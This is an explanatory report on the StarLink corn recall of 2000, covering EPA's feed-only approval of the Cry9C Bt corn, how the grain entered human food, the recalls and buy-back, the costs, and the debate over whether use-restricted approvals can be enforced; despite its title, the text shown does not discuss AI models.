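# The StarLink Corn Recall and Use-Restricted Approval of AI Models

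## What was StarLink corn, and why was it approved only for animals?

StarLink was a yellow corn, genetically engineered to make its own insecticide, that American farmers planted from 1998 to 2000. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed it in animal feed and industrial products such as ethanol but not in human food, because nobody knew whether the insecticide could cause allergies. In September 2000, StarLink turned up in taco shells, and a nationwide recall followed. The case is now a standard example in arguments about whether a regulator can approve a product for one use and forbid it for another. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops*, a 2025 review of engineered crops, still presents it as "a cautionary tale".

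### The insecticide and the allergy question

The insecticide is Cry9C, a protein from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a bacterium whose toxins kill certain insects. Farmers had used Bt sprays for more than 30 years. Bt corn does not need these sprays because developers insert the gene for a Bt toxin into the plant, which then makes the toxin in its own tissues. Caterpillars swallow the toxin when they feed on the plant. StarLink's first target was the European corn borer.

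Unlike the Bt proteins already on the market, Cry9C resisted both digestion and heat. EPA's *Bacillus Thuringiensis Subspecies tolworthi Cry9C Protein and the Genetic Material* (1998), the rule that cleared the protein for animal feed, reports that Cry9C withstood four hours in the stomach enzyme pepsin at a pH of 2, and ten minutes at 90°C. Both results matter because food allergens are typically proteins, and a protein that stays intact longer in the gut is more likely to reach the immune system. EPA's *Draft White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink* (2007) explains that a first exposure primes the immune system, and that later exposures can set off an allergic reaction, anything from an itch to anaphylactic shock.

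Other evidence suggested that Cry9C was safe. Its amino-acid sequence showed no significant match with any known allergen, and a very large oral dose (3,760 milligrams per kilogram of body weight) killed none of the ten test animals. But a poisoning study does not detect allergies, and no other study could establish whether Cry9C would cause them. The FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel, a group of outside scientists who advise EPA on pesticides, gave the fullest explanation in *Food Allergenicity of Cry9C Endotoxin and Other Non-digestible Proteins* (2000). The panel wrote that nearly all the major food allergens that cause severe reactions resist heat and digestion, but that the correlation is loose, so these two properties can be used to screen proteins but not to predict which will be allergens. It compared them to an allergist's skin test, where a patient who tests positive has only a 40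 to 50% chance of reacting to the food. A study in Brown Norway rats had hinted at a problem with Cry9C, but the panel did not consider the rats, or any other animal, a valid model of human food allergy. There was therefore no way for the company to prove the protein safe or for EPA to show that it was dangerous.

### Three agencies and two legal tests

A plant that makes an insecticide counts as a pesticide under American law, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the main role in regulating StarLink. *The StarLink Case*, a paper by Taylor and Tick for the research institute Resources for the Future, describes how the agencies divided the work. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) judged whether an engineered crop threatened other crops. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the company's own safety assessment of everything in the plant except the pesticide. Once the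 crop was on sale, EPA was responsible for how the company marketed it and how farmers used it, though the states did most of the enforcement on farms. FDA was responsible for keeping unlawful residues out of food.

EPA had to apply two tests. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), nobody may sell a pesticide without a registration, which is a licence from EPA. EPA may grant one only if the pesticide will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". These effects include risks to people, and EPA decides whether they are unreasonable by weighing them against the pesticide's economic, social and environmental benefits.

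The second test, from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, applies to any residue the pesticide leaves in food. EPA must find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure", and its description of the test does not include weighing risks against benefits. If a residue passes, EPA can set a tolerance, which is a maximum legal amount, or grant an exemption, which permits any amount. Food containing a pesticide residue that has neither is "adulterated", and selling it is illegal however small the trace.

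EPA generally sets tolerances and exemptions for particular foods, and the act counts animal feed as food. EPA could therefore exempt Cry9C in feed corn without exempting it in corn for people. The result was a split approval, meaning permission to sell a product for one use while another stays forbidden. EPA had not restricted the better-known Bt proteins this way. Its list of exemptions covers Cry1Ab and Cry1Ac in all plant commodities, but Cry9C only in feed corn and in the meat, poultry, milk and eggs of animals that ate it.

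### From all uses to feed only

On April 4, 1997, Plant Genetic Systems (PGS), the company that first applied, sought a registration with no limit on use. It also petitioned for an exemption that would cover "all raw agricultural commodities", according to EPA's *Notice of Filing of Pesticide Petitions* (1997). EPA invited comments on the petition that September and received none.

PGS narrowed its request because of the allergy question. According to Taylor and Tick's chronology, EPA announced on November 26, 1997 that PGS was now seeking a temporary exemption for animal feed alone. EPA granted it on April 10, 1998. Two weeks later, PGS limited its main petition to feed as well. EPA registered StarLink on May 12 and made the feed exemption permanent on May 22.

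EPA based that exemption on a finding of reasonable certainty of no harm, citing the toxicity data and "the limited exposure expected with animal feed use". It did not expect the intact protein to pass into meat, milk or eggs, and noted that cattle fed on soybeans do not pass soy allergens on to people who eat the beef or drink the milk. The finding therefore held only as long as the corn stayed in feed. EPA also decided that it needed no laboratory method for detecting Cry9C, since an exemption has no numerical limit to check. That was reasonable enough for feed, but the lawful amount in human food was zero, and nobody had to supply a test for Cry9C in food.

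The company kept seeking approval for human food. AgrEvo, which had bought the StarLink business and took over the registration in October 1998, petitioned a month later for an exemption covering all food. EPA reviewed the new data, asked for public comment in December 1999 on how to assess such a protein, and put the question to its advisory panel on February 29, 2000. By then AgrEvo had merged into Aventis CropScience. Garst Seed Company, which sold StarLink seed, told the panel that about 2,000 workers had handled the corn without significant allergic reactions. The panel found this unconvincing. Some 20 to 30% of people believe they have a food allergy, so the absence of any complaints from that many workers suggested casual record-keeping, and the workers had breathed the pollen rather than eaten the corn. The panel concluded that there was "no evidence to indicate that Cry9C is or is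 not" a potential food allergen. Its report is dated June 29, 2000, after the third StarLink crop had been planted.

### The terms of the restriction

EPA's *Notice of Pesticide Registration* (1998) sets out the approval in six numbered terms, with a label attached.

Farmers could grow StarLink for animal feed, non-food industrial uses, and seed production. The label barred all of the grain from food and international commerce.

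Corn pollen blows between fields, so any corn within 660 feet of StarLink fell under the same limits. The *Bt Plant-Pesticides Biopesticides Registration Action Document* gives the same figure for the distance seed producers generally had to keep between varieties when growing foundation seed, the stock from which they raise later generations. A 660-foot band around a square 40-acre field covers roughly another 110 acres. Some of that land might belong to a neighbour who had never bought StarLink, and the terms did not require anyone to tell that neighbour.

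**The acreage cap.** EPA first allowed 109,000 acres for feed and industrial use and 11,000 for seed, under a registration that would expire on May 30, 1999. In February 1999, EPA (1999) extended the registration by a year and raised the cap to 2.5 million acres, about twenty times the original, although the allergy question was no closer to being answered. Farmers planted 9,018 acres in 1998, 247,694 in 1999 and 350,420 in 2000, less than half a percent of the country's corn. These plantings were far below the new cap, but the 1999 crop was about twice what the original cap allowed.

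Sources disagree about whether the May 1998 registration required signed agreements with growers. Taylor and Tick, relying on a 2001 EPA fact sheet, describe the agreements as a condition of the registration. Harl, Ginder and colleagues also treat them as part of the terms in *The StarLink Situation*, an analysis written in Iowa during the recall. Yet the six numbered terms of 1998 do not include them, and the label required only that informational material go out with the seed. The agreements may have been added through the February 1999 amendment, which required AgrEvo to carry out a plan it had proposed in a letter that January for directing the grain to feed or industry. EPA had explicitly required such agreements before. In a 1995 registration limited to seed production, EPA (1995) told another firm, Mycogen, to sign a written agreement with every grower who worked with it.

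Harl and colleagues reproduce a StarLink agreement form dated April 2000, which not every grower signed. In it, the grower promises to feed the grain on the farm or sell it only for domestic feed or industrial use, and to treat corn from the buffer the same way. The only penalty in the passages they quote is losing the chance to plant StarLink in 2001.

**Liability for customers.** Under the notice, PGS, and AgrEvo after it, was "liable for the actions of its customers" in meeting the terms. EPA had used a similar clause since 1995 for limited registrations, under which companies grew engineered plants only to produce seed and were responsible for their "cooperators". Cooperators are growers the company has chosen to work with and can presumably supervise, whereas customers include anyone who buys a bag of seed. The sanction in the notice was cancellation of the registration, which could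 stop future sales but not recover grain already sold. *Statement by Stephen Johnson EPA Deputy Assistant Administrator for Pesticides Regarding StarLink* held Aventis responsible for keeping the corn in animal feed, and EPA's position after the recall was that the company had failed in that duty.

The 1998 notice is mostly about insects. Two of its six terms concern refuges, the plots of ordinary corn that farmers had to plant nearby so that pests would evolve resistance to the toxin more slowly. To have the expiry date removed, PGS had to report on ten further matters, all concerning insects, including resistance monitoring, effects on insect predators, and the dose of toxin in the plant. None of the ten concerned allergy or where the harvest went. PGS did have to keep a database of sales by state and county, but it covered only the seed sold to farms and did not track the grain that left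 them.

### Why both sides accepted a partial approval

A feed-only licence appealed to the company mainly because it saved time. Harl and colleagues describe a "gold rush" atmosphere in the late 1990s, with biotechnology firms under pressure to show a return on heavy investment and establish themselves in the new seed market before their rivals. A feed licence was also valuable in itself, since about 80% of American corn went to animal feed, by the figures in EPA's *White Paper on the Possible Presence of Cry9C Protein*. Another selling point was that StarLink might kill corn borers that had become resistant to competing Bt corn. Data that PGS cited to EPA indicated that StarLink's toxin, Cry9C, binds to a different site in the insect from the toxins in those varieties.

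The company also seems to have expected the restriction to be temporary. In its press release *Cry9C Bt enters final stages of regulatory approval process* (1999), AgrEvo anticipated an expanded registration within the year and said that extensive testing had shown no sign of allergenic potential. The 1998 label allowed seed producers to store their harvest until EPA granted a registration "for full commercial use". A firm that expects a restriction to lapse soon has less reason to build expensive separate channels for its grain, though no document from the company states this reasoning.

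EPA judged that StarLink's benefits against corn pests outweighed its risks as long as Cry9C stayed out of human food. Refusing approval would also have been legally awkward. Taylor and Tick point out that EPA and FDA often approved products for animals only, and that the agencies' statutes don't explicitly let them reject a safe animal use because they doubt that anyone can keep the product out of human food.

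It is debatable whether EPA should have counted such doubts in its safety finding. The food test covers "all anticipated dietary exposures", and an illegal diversion is arguably not an anticipated one. Pesticide regulation has long relied on a similar assumption. EPA sets a tolerance at the most residue that should remain if the farmer follows the label. With a sprayed chemical, the farmer controls how much gets into the crop, and some of it washes off or breaks down afterwards. Cry9C was inside the kernel, so it went wherever the kernel went. In the 1998 rule, EPA considered whether people might take in Cry9C through the skin, by inhalation, in drinking water, or in meat, poultry, milk and eggs, but it did not estimate how much feed corn might end up at a flour mill.

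## How did StarLink get into human food, and what did it take to get it out?

Keeping StarLink out of flour mills depended on people increasingly removed from EPA. EPA's terms bound the company that held the registration, which licensed StarLink to about a dozen seed firms. Their dealers sold the seed to about 2,500 farmers, who sold much of their harvest to grain elevators. Elevators store corn from the surrounding district and ship it to feedlots, mills and ports. The elevators and mills had made no promises to EPA, and StarLink looked like any other yellow corn.

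### Seed dealers and farmers

Garst sold nearly all of the seed. In *The Gene Food Segregation Fantasy*, an investigation for *Fortune* magazine, O'Reilly (2001) explains that the company relied heavily on farmers who spent the winter selling seed to relatives and neighbours. These part-time salesmen therefore often had to explain the federal restriction.

Some of the paperwork did not make the ban on food use clear to farmers. Harl and colleagues reproduce what was apparently the text of the bag tag. It covers insect protection, warns in capital letters that the wrong herbicide could destroy the crop, and refers the buyer to a separate guide for details, but it does not mention food. At least one seller's order form allowed the customer to use the seed for "producing grain for feeding or processing". Milling corn into flour is processing, so the form permitted a use that EPA had forbidden.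 Other documents, including an Aventis brochure for the 2000 season, did state the limits. Garst's president, David Witherspoon, told O'Reilly that the company had sent StarLink farmers 15 mailings.

Iowa's attorney general, Thomas Miller, said that "the vast majority" of farmers had not signed the grower agreements. A few weeks after the contamination became news, growers received forms to sign and return, apparently backdated to before spring planting. Aventis executives denied any part in the mailing, according to O'Reilly. *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare* (Carter and Smith, 2006) attributes the mailing to Aventis and says the forms were backdated to April 2000. The agreement form that Harl and colleagues quote has the same date, so farmers may not have seen that form before they planted.

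Many growers said they had not known about the restriction, including Ralph Klemme, who headed the agriculture committee of the Iowa House of Representatives. John Wichtrich, a vice president of Aventis, conceded that some growers had not known and others had forgotten. He said StarLink often took up a small part of a large farm, and "sometimes farmers just harvested it all together".

Neil Harl suspected that the sellers didn't much want to be clear about the restrictions. He asked O'Reilly what farmer would buy seed that required a 660-foot buffer and separate storage after harvest. Witherspoon disagreed with Harl, but officials at both Garst and Aventis implied to O'Reilly that any lapses came from their confidence that the EPA would soon approve StarLink for food.

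Corn pollen drifts, so the gene could spread to neighbouring fields even when a farmer followed every instruction. Miller believed most producers had never heard of the buffer requirement. A neighbour whose corn had picked up StarLink pollen had no reliable way to tell and would have delivered it to the elevator as ordinary corn. Harl and colleagues thought cross-pollination might have been a major source of the problem, though they had no measurements of it.

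### Elevators, mills and other companies' seed

Grain elevators stored StarLink in the same bins as other corn. The corn trade normally mixes grain from many farms in shared storage and transport, a practice called commingling. By mid-October 2000, some in the trade estimated that 267 elevators had taken in StarLink.

Most of the StarLink in food came from the 1999 harvest, according to O'Reilly. That year's crop was large, and farmers had kept much of it in their own bins under a government loan programme. According to Harl and colleagues, farmers moved this corn into elevators just before the 2000 harvest, when elevator managers had no reason to suspect it contained StarLink.

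Some buyers had tried to protect themselves by listing the varieties they would or would not accept, but such lists work only if sellers know which variety they are selling. The wet millers, who make corn syrup and starch, had put StarLink on a list of unwanted varieties in 1998. Azteca Milling, whose Texas plant supplied the corn for the first recalled taco shells, said it bought only from farmers under contract to grow varieties on its own list, none of them genetically modified.

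Even permitted industrial uses could bring StarLink into plants that made food. Members of the Corn Refiners Association made ethanol in the same plants as food ingredients. Only a limited number of dry-mill ethanol plants, which made no food, could take StarLink.

The protein also turned up in seed not sold as StarLink. In November 2000, after farmers complained that their conventional corn was testing positive, Garst found Cry9C in a hybrid it had produced in 1998. "We do not know how it got there," Witherspoon said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *StarLink Protein Discovered in Another Variety of Corn*. Taylor and Tick report that by April 2001, at least 78 American seed companies had found some Cry9C in their seed corn. A farmer could now grow the protein without buying StarLink or living near anyone who had. That July, FDA found StarLink DNA in white corn chips, although developers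 had put the gene only into yellow corn and many manufacturers had switched to white corn to avoid it.

### The 1999 survey

Aventis had evidence of leakage nine months before the public did. In December 1999, a compliance survey it had promised EPA covered 230 StarLink growers. Two had sold their corn for food or export. Another 12.6%, about 29 farmers, did not know what happened to their corn after they sold it.

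The survey's result of two in 230, or less than 1%, probably understated the leakage. An Aventis executive told O'Reilly that Garst had conducted the survey right after the harvest, when most of the corn was still on the farms, so farmers could not report sales they had not yet made. The 29 farmers who had lost track of their corn were more worrying, since an elevator could have sent it anywhere.

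Aventis sent the survey results to EPA in January 2000, according to Carter and Smith, before farmers planted the third and largest StarLink crop. The public didn't learn of the survey until September 2001, from the *New York Times*. Another warning came in the spring of 2000, when Japan began testing American corn. Between April and September, 67% of the feed-corn shipments bound for Japan tested positive for StarLink, which was not supposed to leave the United States.

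### How much leakage was enough?

StarLink made up less than half a percent of American corn, and a simplified calculation helps to explain how it still caused so much trouble. The acreage and test sensitivity figures come from EPA's *Draft White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein* (2007), but the calculation is only an illustration and does not estimate how much actually leaked.

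If StarLink yields as much per acre as other corn, and whatever leaks mixes evenly through the whole supply, its share of the mixture is roughly its share of the crop multiplied by the fraction that leaks. In 2000, StarLink was 0.43% of the national corn acreage, and the standard test could detect about 0.125%, or one kernel in 800. A leak of 29% of the StarLink crop (0.125 / 0.43) would have brought all of the country's corn up to the detection limit. In the state where StarLink was most common, it made up 1.5% of the corn planted, so a leak of about 8% of that state's StarLink would have brought the state's own corn up to the limit.

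Corn at the detection limit can pass a test, because a sample may happen to contain no StarLink kernels. Testers commonly checked three samples of 800 kernels each, according to Lin, Price and Allen in *Where No Cry9C Corn Should Have Gone Before*. If one kernel in 800 is StarLink, the chance of finding at least one among 2,400 is about 95%.

A single bushel of StarLink could bring 800 bushels of corn up to the detection limit, but grain mixes unevenly, so some loads contained a lot of StarLink and most contained none. Aventis estimated that in March 2001 elevators held more than 430 million bushels of corn mixed with StarLink, most of it from 1999. At 150 bushels an acre, StarLink's 1999 acreage would have produced about 37 million bushels, less than a tenth of that amount.

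Mixing StarLink with other corn lowered any allergy risk from each mouthful, since that risk depends on the dose. But the legal limit in food was zero, so mixing multiplied the amount of grain that nobody could legally sell for food. Lin and colleagues, economists at USDA, considered a zero limit impossible to meet with the farming, handling and testing methods then available.

Buyers also paid too little to cover the cost of separation. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate of 22 cents a bushel for segregating non-biotech corn to a standard that still allowed about 5% of other corn. Early in the incident, buyers generally paid only 7 to 12 cents a bushel extra for StarLink-free corn, and later they paid little or nothing extra.

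### The discovery

Campaigners against genetically engineered crops found StarLink in food. Larry Bohlen, who worked for Friends of the Earth, had asked farmers and grain elevator operators how they kept StarLink separate from other corn, and learned that they mostly did not. In late July 2000 he went to a Safeway near his home in Maryland and filled a cart with corn products. Friends of the Earth belonged to Genetically Engineered Food Alert, a coalition that had just begun a campaign against engineered ingredients. The products went to Genetic ID, an Iowa laboratory that routinely checked commodity shipments bound for Europe.

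Genetic ID found StarLink DNA in taco shells that Kraft sold under the Taco Bell brand, and the *Washington Post* reported the result on September 18. Some officials and a biotechnology trade group doubted the test. Kraft ran its own tests, confirmed the finding, and on September 22 recalled all the Taco Bell shells it had sold through supermarkets, more than a million boxes. The recall did not cover Taco Bell restaurants, which used a different supplier.

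FDA could not check the finding itself because it had no test for StarLink, and EPA had not required one when it approved the corn for feed. Bohlen told O'Reilly that on the day of Kraft's recall, FDA was faxing him to ask for some of his taco shells. An FDA spokeswoman declined to comment on the agency's role. FDA developed a test with help from Aventis, and on October 26, more than five weeks after the newspaper story, it ordered its field offices to start sampling foods.

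### Recalls, buy-back and testing

Other companies soon followed Kraft. Safeway recalled its own taco shells, and their manufacturer, Mission Foods, withdrew all its yellow-corn products. Kellogg shut a plant because its suppliers could not certify their corn. Lin and colleagues count nearly 300 recalled products, including more than 80 kinds of taco shell and nearly 100 foods served in restaurants.

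Aventis told seed distributors on September 26 to stop selling StarLink, and on October 12, under pressure from EPA, it gave up the registration. To deal with corn already grown, Aventis and the government announced a buy-back on September 29. USDA's Commodity Credit Corporation, which finances farm programmes, would buy StarLink and buffer corn at the local price plus 25 cents a bushel, and Aventis would reimburse the Corporation. Farmers who fed the corn to their own animals, which they were already supposed to do, also received the 25 cents. USDA's *StarLink Corn* (2000), a notice to warehouse operators, adds that Aventis had asked growers to keep the corn on their farms until further notice. Under the original terms, the buyers would also mix confetti or some other marker into the grain so that people could identify StarLink by sight.

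At first the offer excluded corn that had already left the farm, which was the hardest part of the problem. Wichtrich estimated in October that 88% of the StarLink was still on farms or had gone to feed, but that 9 million bushels from the new harvest had gone elsewhere. Agreements with state attorneys general then extended compensation to grain elevators. By October 27, officials said they had traced all but 1.2 million bushels of an 80-million-bushel crop. StarLink yielded only about 52.5 million bushels in 2000, so the larger figure presumably includes buffer corn. The 80 million bushels covered only the 2000 crop. Older grain was already mixed into the general supply and had to be tested load by load.

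Testing for StarLink was difficult for grain elevators. Jerry Rowe, who managed one in Dalton City, Illinois, told O'Reilly that he unloaded a truck every two minutes at peak times, but a test took five. His probe could also miss StarLink in a far corner of the truck. If a nearby processor rejected his corn, he would have to pay 20 cents a bushel to ship it to Cedar Rapids and sell it there for 8 cents less, a loss of about 13% on a bushel worth $2.14.

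FDA and USDA issued testing guidance, and Aventis supplied free kits. Over the following years, more than 400 facilities ran over 4 million tests on more than 4 billion bushels. EPA reports that about 9.5% of the grain tested positive in the spring and summer of 2001, and about 0.01% in the year to September 2006.

The estimated amount of Cry9C that people ate fell even more steeply. EPA calculated that 99.9% of Americans consumed less than 57 micrograms a day in 2000. The comparable high-end figure for 2006 was 0.007 micrograms, roughly 8,000 times lower. Part of this drop is due to better data, because the 2006 figure is based on measurements of actual grain, while EPA deliberately used pessimistic assumptions for 2000. Its advisory panel considered the 2000 estimate too high, and Aventis's own estimate at the time was about seven times lower. But the 2006 figure is far below even Aventis's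 estimate, and the decline in positive tests also suggests that people were eating less Cry9C.

By 2006 so little Cry9C was left that removing the few positive loads made almost no difference to exposure. FDA withdrew its testing guidance in April 2008 on EPA's recommendation (EPA, 2008). By then the industry had tested for StarLink for more than seven years, although farmers had grown it for only three seasons.

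### Who paid

Aventis bore the largest identifiable costs. Industry experts put the cost of the initial purchase programme at about $68 million, and Aventis expected to spend around $100 million on finding and buying back the corn that had left farms. Its executives did not dispute suggestions that the total might reach hundreds of millions. In March 2001, USDA announced that it would cover part of the seed clean-up by spending $15 million to $20 million to buy contaminated seed from small companies before farmers could plant it.

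Taco Bell restaurants lost customers even though they had not sold the recalled shells. Their parent company, Tricon Global Restaurants, agreed in June 2001 to pay franchise owners $60 million for lost sales. Aventis, Garst, Kraft and several corn processors also reached a $9 million settlement in a suit by consumers who complained of allergic reactions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Judge approves $9 million settlement in bioengineered-corn suit*.

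StarLink's effect on trade is harder to estimate. USDA cut its forecast for corn exports from 2.175 billion bushels before the discovery to 2 billion by March 2001. From November 2000 to June 2001, Japan bought 35% less American corn for starch than a year earlier, and South Korea bought 34% less for food manufacturing. But Lin and colleagues attribute most of the decline in exports to competition, including large harvests in Argentina and Brazil and subsidised Chinese corn. They also note that some of the corn Japan refused was sold elsewhere.

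Carter and Smith estimated StarLink's effect on the price of corn by comparing it with the price of sorghum, a close substitute in animal feed that has no genetically modified varieties. The ratio of corn's price to sorghum's had been stable for 25 years, but it fell by about 15% in July 2000. They used the earlier relationship to forecast what corn would otherwise have cost, and found that corn was 6.8% cheaper than forecast (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 9.4%) and that the effect lasted at least a year. The rest of the fall in the ratio came from a rise in the price of sorghum.

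The timing casts some doubt on this estimate, because the ratio broke two months before the *Washington Post* story, and the story itself hardly moved prices. Carter and Smith think traders had already anticipated the problem, which is plausible given Japan's test results. But they do not identify any StarLink news in the week of the break, so something else may have contributed.

Farmers who had never planted StarLink sued over lower prices and contamination of their crops and equipment. They won a $110 million settlement in 2003, with expected payments of about $1 or $2 an acre, according to University of Illinois' *StarLink Settlement Deadline* (2003). A year later, the fund had grown to $112.2 million and drawn more than 150,000 claims, according to Radio Iowa's *Farmers may soon get settlement money for Starlink corn* (2004). That works out to less than $750 per claim. About 8,000 Nebraska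 farmers settled separately for up to $11 million, according to Third World Network's *Farmers US$11 Million StarLink Settlement* (2004). American corn brought in about $17 billion a year, so if Carter and Smith are right, a 6.8% price drop cost growers more than $1 billion, and the settlements covered roughly a tenth of that.

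## Does StarLink show that use-restricted approvals cannot be enforced?

After the recall, many people concluded that EPA should never have approved StarLink for feed alone. Their argument has four steps:

1. EPA's restriction was clear: StarLink was not to enter human food.
2. StarLink entered human food within three growing seasons.
3. It did so because the grain trade mixes corn from many farms, and not only because some people were careless.
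4. Regulators should therefore not approve a product for one use while forbidding another.

The first step is true of EPA's own terms, but not of everything the seed sellers gave to farmers. The second is a matter of record, and the third mostly holds. The fourth is too strong a conclusion to draw from StarLink, which combined several weaknesses that many other restricted products do not share.

### EPA gives up split approvals

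On March 7, 2001, EPA announced that it would grant no more split registrations for biotech products. Companies would now need data showing that a product was safe for both animals and people, according to *U.S. Agency to Buy Back Corn Seed Mixed with StarLink Variety* (2001), a State Department bulletin. The industry welcomed the decision. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group, had called on September 25, 2000, three days after Kraft's recall, for an end to partial approvals, according to its *BIO reaffirms support of EPA decision to end 'split' biotech crop approvals* (2001). Environmentalists and food manufacturers asked for the same thing that week.

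The policy was probably easy to agree on because it required so little change. According to the magazine brief *Anti-borer corn seed still has a few bugs*, StarLink was the only biotech crop that EPA had ever approved for feed but not for food. EPA therefore also drew a general rule from a single case.

Two months earlier, in its January notice on cancelling StarLink's registration, EPA had said that anyone who wanted to use StarLink again would have to show either that it would stay out of human food or that it was safe to eat (quoted in Van Cleve, 2002, *Regulating Environmental and Safety Hazards of Agricultural Biotechnology for a Sustainable World*). The March policy, which covered biotech products in general, allowed only the second option.

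Taylor and Tick asked whether EPA needed to clarify the new policy's legal basis, since neither statute explicitly allows the agency to refuse an approval because a crop might spread beyond its approved uses. The food test's reference to anticipated exposures might provide that basis. After StarLink was found in taco shells, a company selling feed-only corn through ordinary grain elevators would struggle to argue that nobody anticipated its illegal diversion into food. The argument might still work for a crop with its own supply chain.

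Taylor and Tick also suggested that a blanket policy might wrongly exclude a crop containing a substance that is valuable in animal nutrition but undesirable in human food. They asked how sure a regulator should be of containment before making an exception, but did not answer the question.

### Was the grain system to blame, or carelessness?

Van Cleve, a Washington lawyer, put much of the blame on EPA. He called its labelling rules "paper" requirements because the grain system could not realistically keep StarLink separate without far more enforcement. He found no sign in the public record that the government had punished Aventis or any seed dealer, farmer or grain elevator for ignoring the restrictions, and he considered this close to an admission that the rules had been unenforceable from the start. He added that USDA and FDA seem to have had no meaningful part in reviewing EPA's plan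 for controlling distribution, although they probably understood the problem better than EPA did.

Yet Van Cleve also thought the failure was avoidable. He believed EPA had enough legal authority to make every business in the chain responsible for its part and to require monitoring before the seed went on sale. He conceded that the market might then have rejected the seed because of the extra cost and liability. If so, strict enforcement would have kept StarLink out of food mainly by keeping it from being planted, as EPA's 2001 policy does. Similarly, in 1999 AgrEvo held back another of its products, LibertyLink soybeans, at the urging of growers' groups because some importing countries had not cleared them.

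Better paperwork would probably have kept some StarLink corn out of human food. A farmer who signed a clear agreement each spring would have been less likely to forget the restriction, and an elevator that knew which of its customers grew StarLink could have asked them about each load. But no agreement with StarLink growers could have stopped pollen from drifting onto a neighbour's field, or removed Cry9C from the seed of companies that had never sold StarLink. USDA estimated in March 2001 that up to 1% of the corn seed for that spring might contain Cry9C. Experts thought drifting pollen was the most likely cause.

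These leaks were small compared with a truckload of StarLink that a farmer hauled to the elevator, so the third step of the argument needs a qualification. The way farmers grow and trade corn made some leakage unavoidable, but every trace counted as a violation only because the limit was zero.

### How restrictions on other products have fared

Refusing approval altogether does not guarantee containment either. Lundquist (2014), in *Unapproved Genetically Modified Corn*, describes an Oregon farmer who sprayed stray wheat with herbicide and found that it survived. Tests showed it was an engineered type that Monsanto had field-tested between 1998 and 2005. No agency had approved engineered wheat for sale. When USDA announced the discovery in May 2013, Japan and South Korea stopped importing American wheat until they had test results.

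LibertyLink rice 601, an engineered variety that was not approved for any use, turned up in the food supply in 2006. Foreign buyers banned American long-grain rice, which hurt many farmers who had never grown the engineered kind. Lundquist counts nearly two dozen breaches of the biotechnology rules since the mid-1990s.

A flat ban still reduces the problem, because trials are much smaller than commercial crops. EPA's 1997 permit for testing StarLink covered 3,305 acres, less than 1% of the StarLink acreage farmers planted in 2000. But the rice and wheat cases show that regulators have to enforce a ban too, and that even a small escape can close export markets.

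Some crops stay separate from the food supply reasonably well. Farmers grow high-erucic rapeseed for an oil used in lubricants and plastics, and food rules tightly limit erucic acid in cooking oil. Amylase corn makes an enzyme that helps turn starch into ethanol, and farmers grow it under contract for particular ethanol plants. Neither has caused a recall like StarLink's. Amylase corn is an easier case. FDA did not object to people eating it, so a stray load is legal, though it can spoil a miller's product.

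Both crops have buyers who pay for the special trait and so want the harvest kept separate. StarLink's trait was useful only to the farmer, and only while the corn was growing, so a feedlot had no reason to prefer StarLink to any other corn. Taylor and Tick expected the market to build separate channels wherever a crop's identity was worth money, but doubted that it would do so just to satisfy a regulation. Contracts alone are not enough, though, because Azteca's contracts did not keep StarLink out of the taco shells.

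EPA continued to approve crops with use restrictions after StarLink. In October 2001, it renewed its approval of other kinds of Bt corn with limits on how farmers could plant them. Farmers had to sign a statement every year that they knew of these limits, according to the State Department's International Information Programs (2001). A farmer who plants too small a refuge of non-Bt corn may help insects evolve resistance, but the harvest remains legal to eat, so EPA could tolerate imperfect compliance.

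Prescription drugs are a more extreme case. FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but American doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others. The approval mainly limits what the manufacturer can claim in its marketing, and the law leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, who has medical training and knows the patient. Drugs therefore show that an approval for named uses can work provided the law accepts other uses and someone competent judges each one, but they do not show that a regulator can confine a product to its approved uses.

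### Did StarLink hurt anyone?

Nobody has shown that StarLink caused an allergic reaction, which might suggest that the restriction was unnecessary or that its failure did not matter. The main evidence comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which investigated complaints that consumers had sent to FDA.

CDC's *Investigation of Human Health Effects* (2001) began with 51 people who had felt ill after eating corn products. CDC excluded 23, including 12 whose companions at the meal had also fallen ill, which pointed to an infection. The other 28 appeared to have had allergic reactions, and 17 of them gave blood. An FDA laboratory tested the samples for IgE antibodies to Cry9C. IgE is the type of antibody that causes immediate allergic reactions.

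For comparison, the laboratory tested 21 blood samples taken before 1996, before anyone grew StarLink commercially, and samples from six people with multiple allergies. A result counted as positive if it was more than 2.5 times the average of the pre-1996 samples. In the first run, the threshold was 0.245, and the highest reading among the people who had complained was 0.107. Nobody tested positive in any run, and a University of Maryland laboratory found very similar patterns in the same samples.

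CDC could not confirm that its test would detect a Cry9C allergy, because it had no blood from a person known to have one. The laboratory showed that the test worked on goats immunised with Cry9C and on people allergic to cats, grass or peanuts. Some food allergies also occur without detectable IgE, so the test could miss them. CDC concluded that it had found no evidence that Cry9C had caused allergic reactions but could not rule it out.

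Many of these people may also never have eaten StarLink. Taylor and Tick report that government tests found no StarLink in 10 of 11 food samples from people who had complained. This makes StarLink a less likely cause of their symptoms, but it also makes their blood weak evidence of what Cry9C does to people who eat it.

One of the people who complained, a Florida optometrist named Keith Finger, later took a more direct test. He had told EPA's advisory panel that he was allergic to StarLink despite his negative blood test. Doctors in Cincinnati gave him StarLink corn, other corn and a placebo on different days, according to a news story reposted by CropChoice. Neither he nor the doctors knew which was which. *A negative, double-blind, placebo-controlled challenge to genetically modified corn* (Sutton, Assa'ad et al., 2003) reported that he did not react. This is good evidence that Finger was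 not allergic to StarLink, but it doesn't rule out an allergy in other people.

EPA's advisers tried to estimate the risk from what they knew about the Cry9C protein and how much of it people ate. The FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel's *Assessment of Scientific Information Concerning StarLink Corn* (2000), the report of a November meeting, listed six warning signs, such as resistance to digestion and a molecular size typical of allergens. Cry9C showed all six to some degree. But its amino-acid sequence did not resemble that of any known allergen, and the panel would have expected such a resemblance in a protein in its highest risk category. The panel therefore judged there was a "medium likelihood" that Cry9C was a potential allergen.

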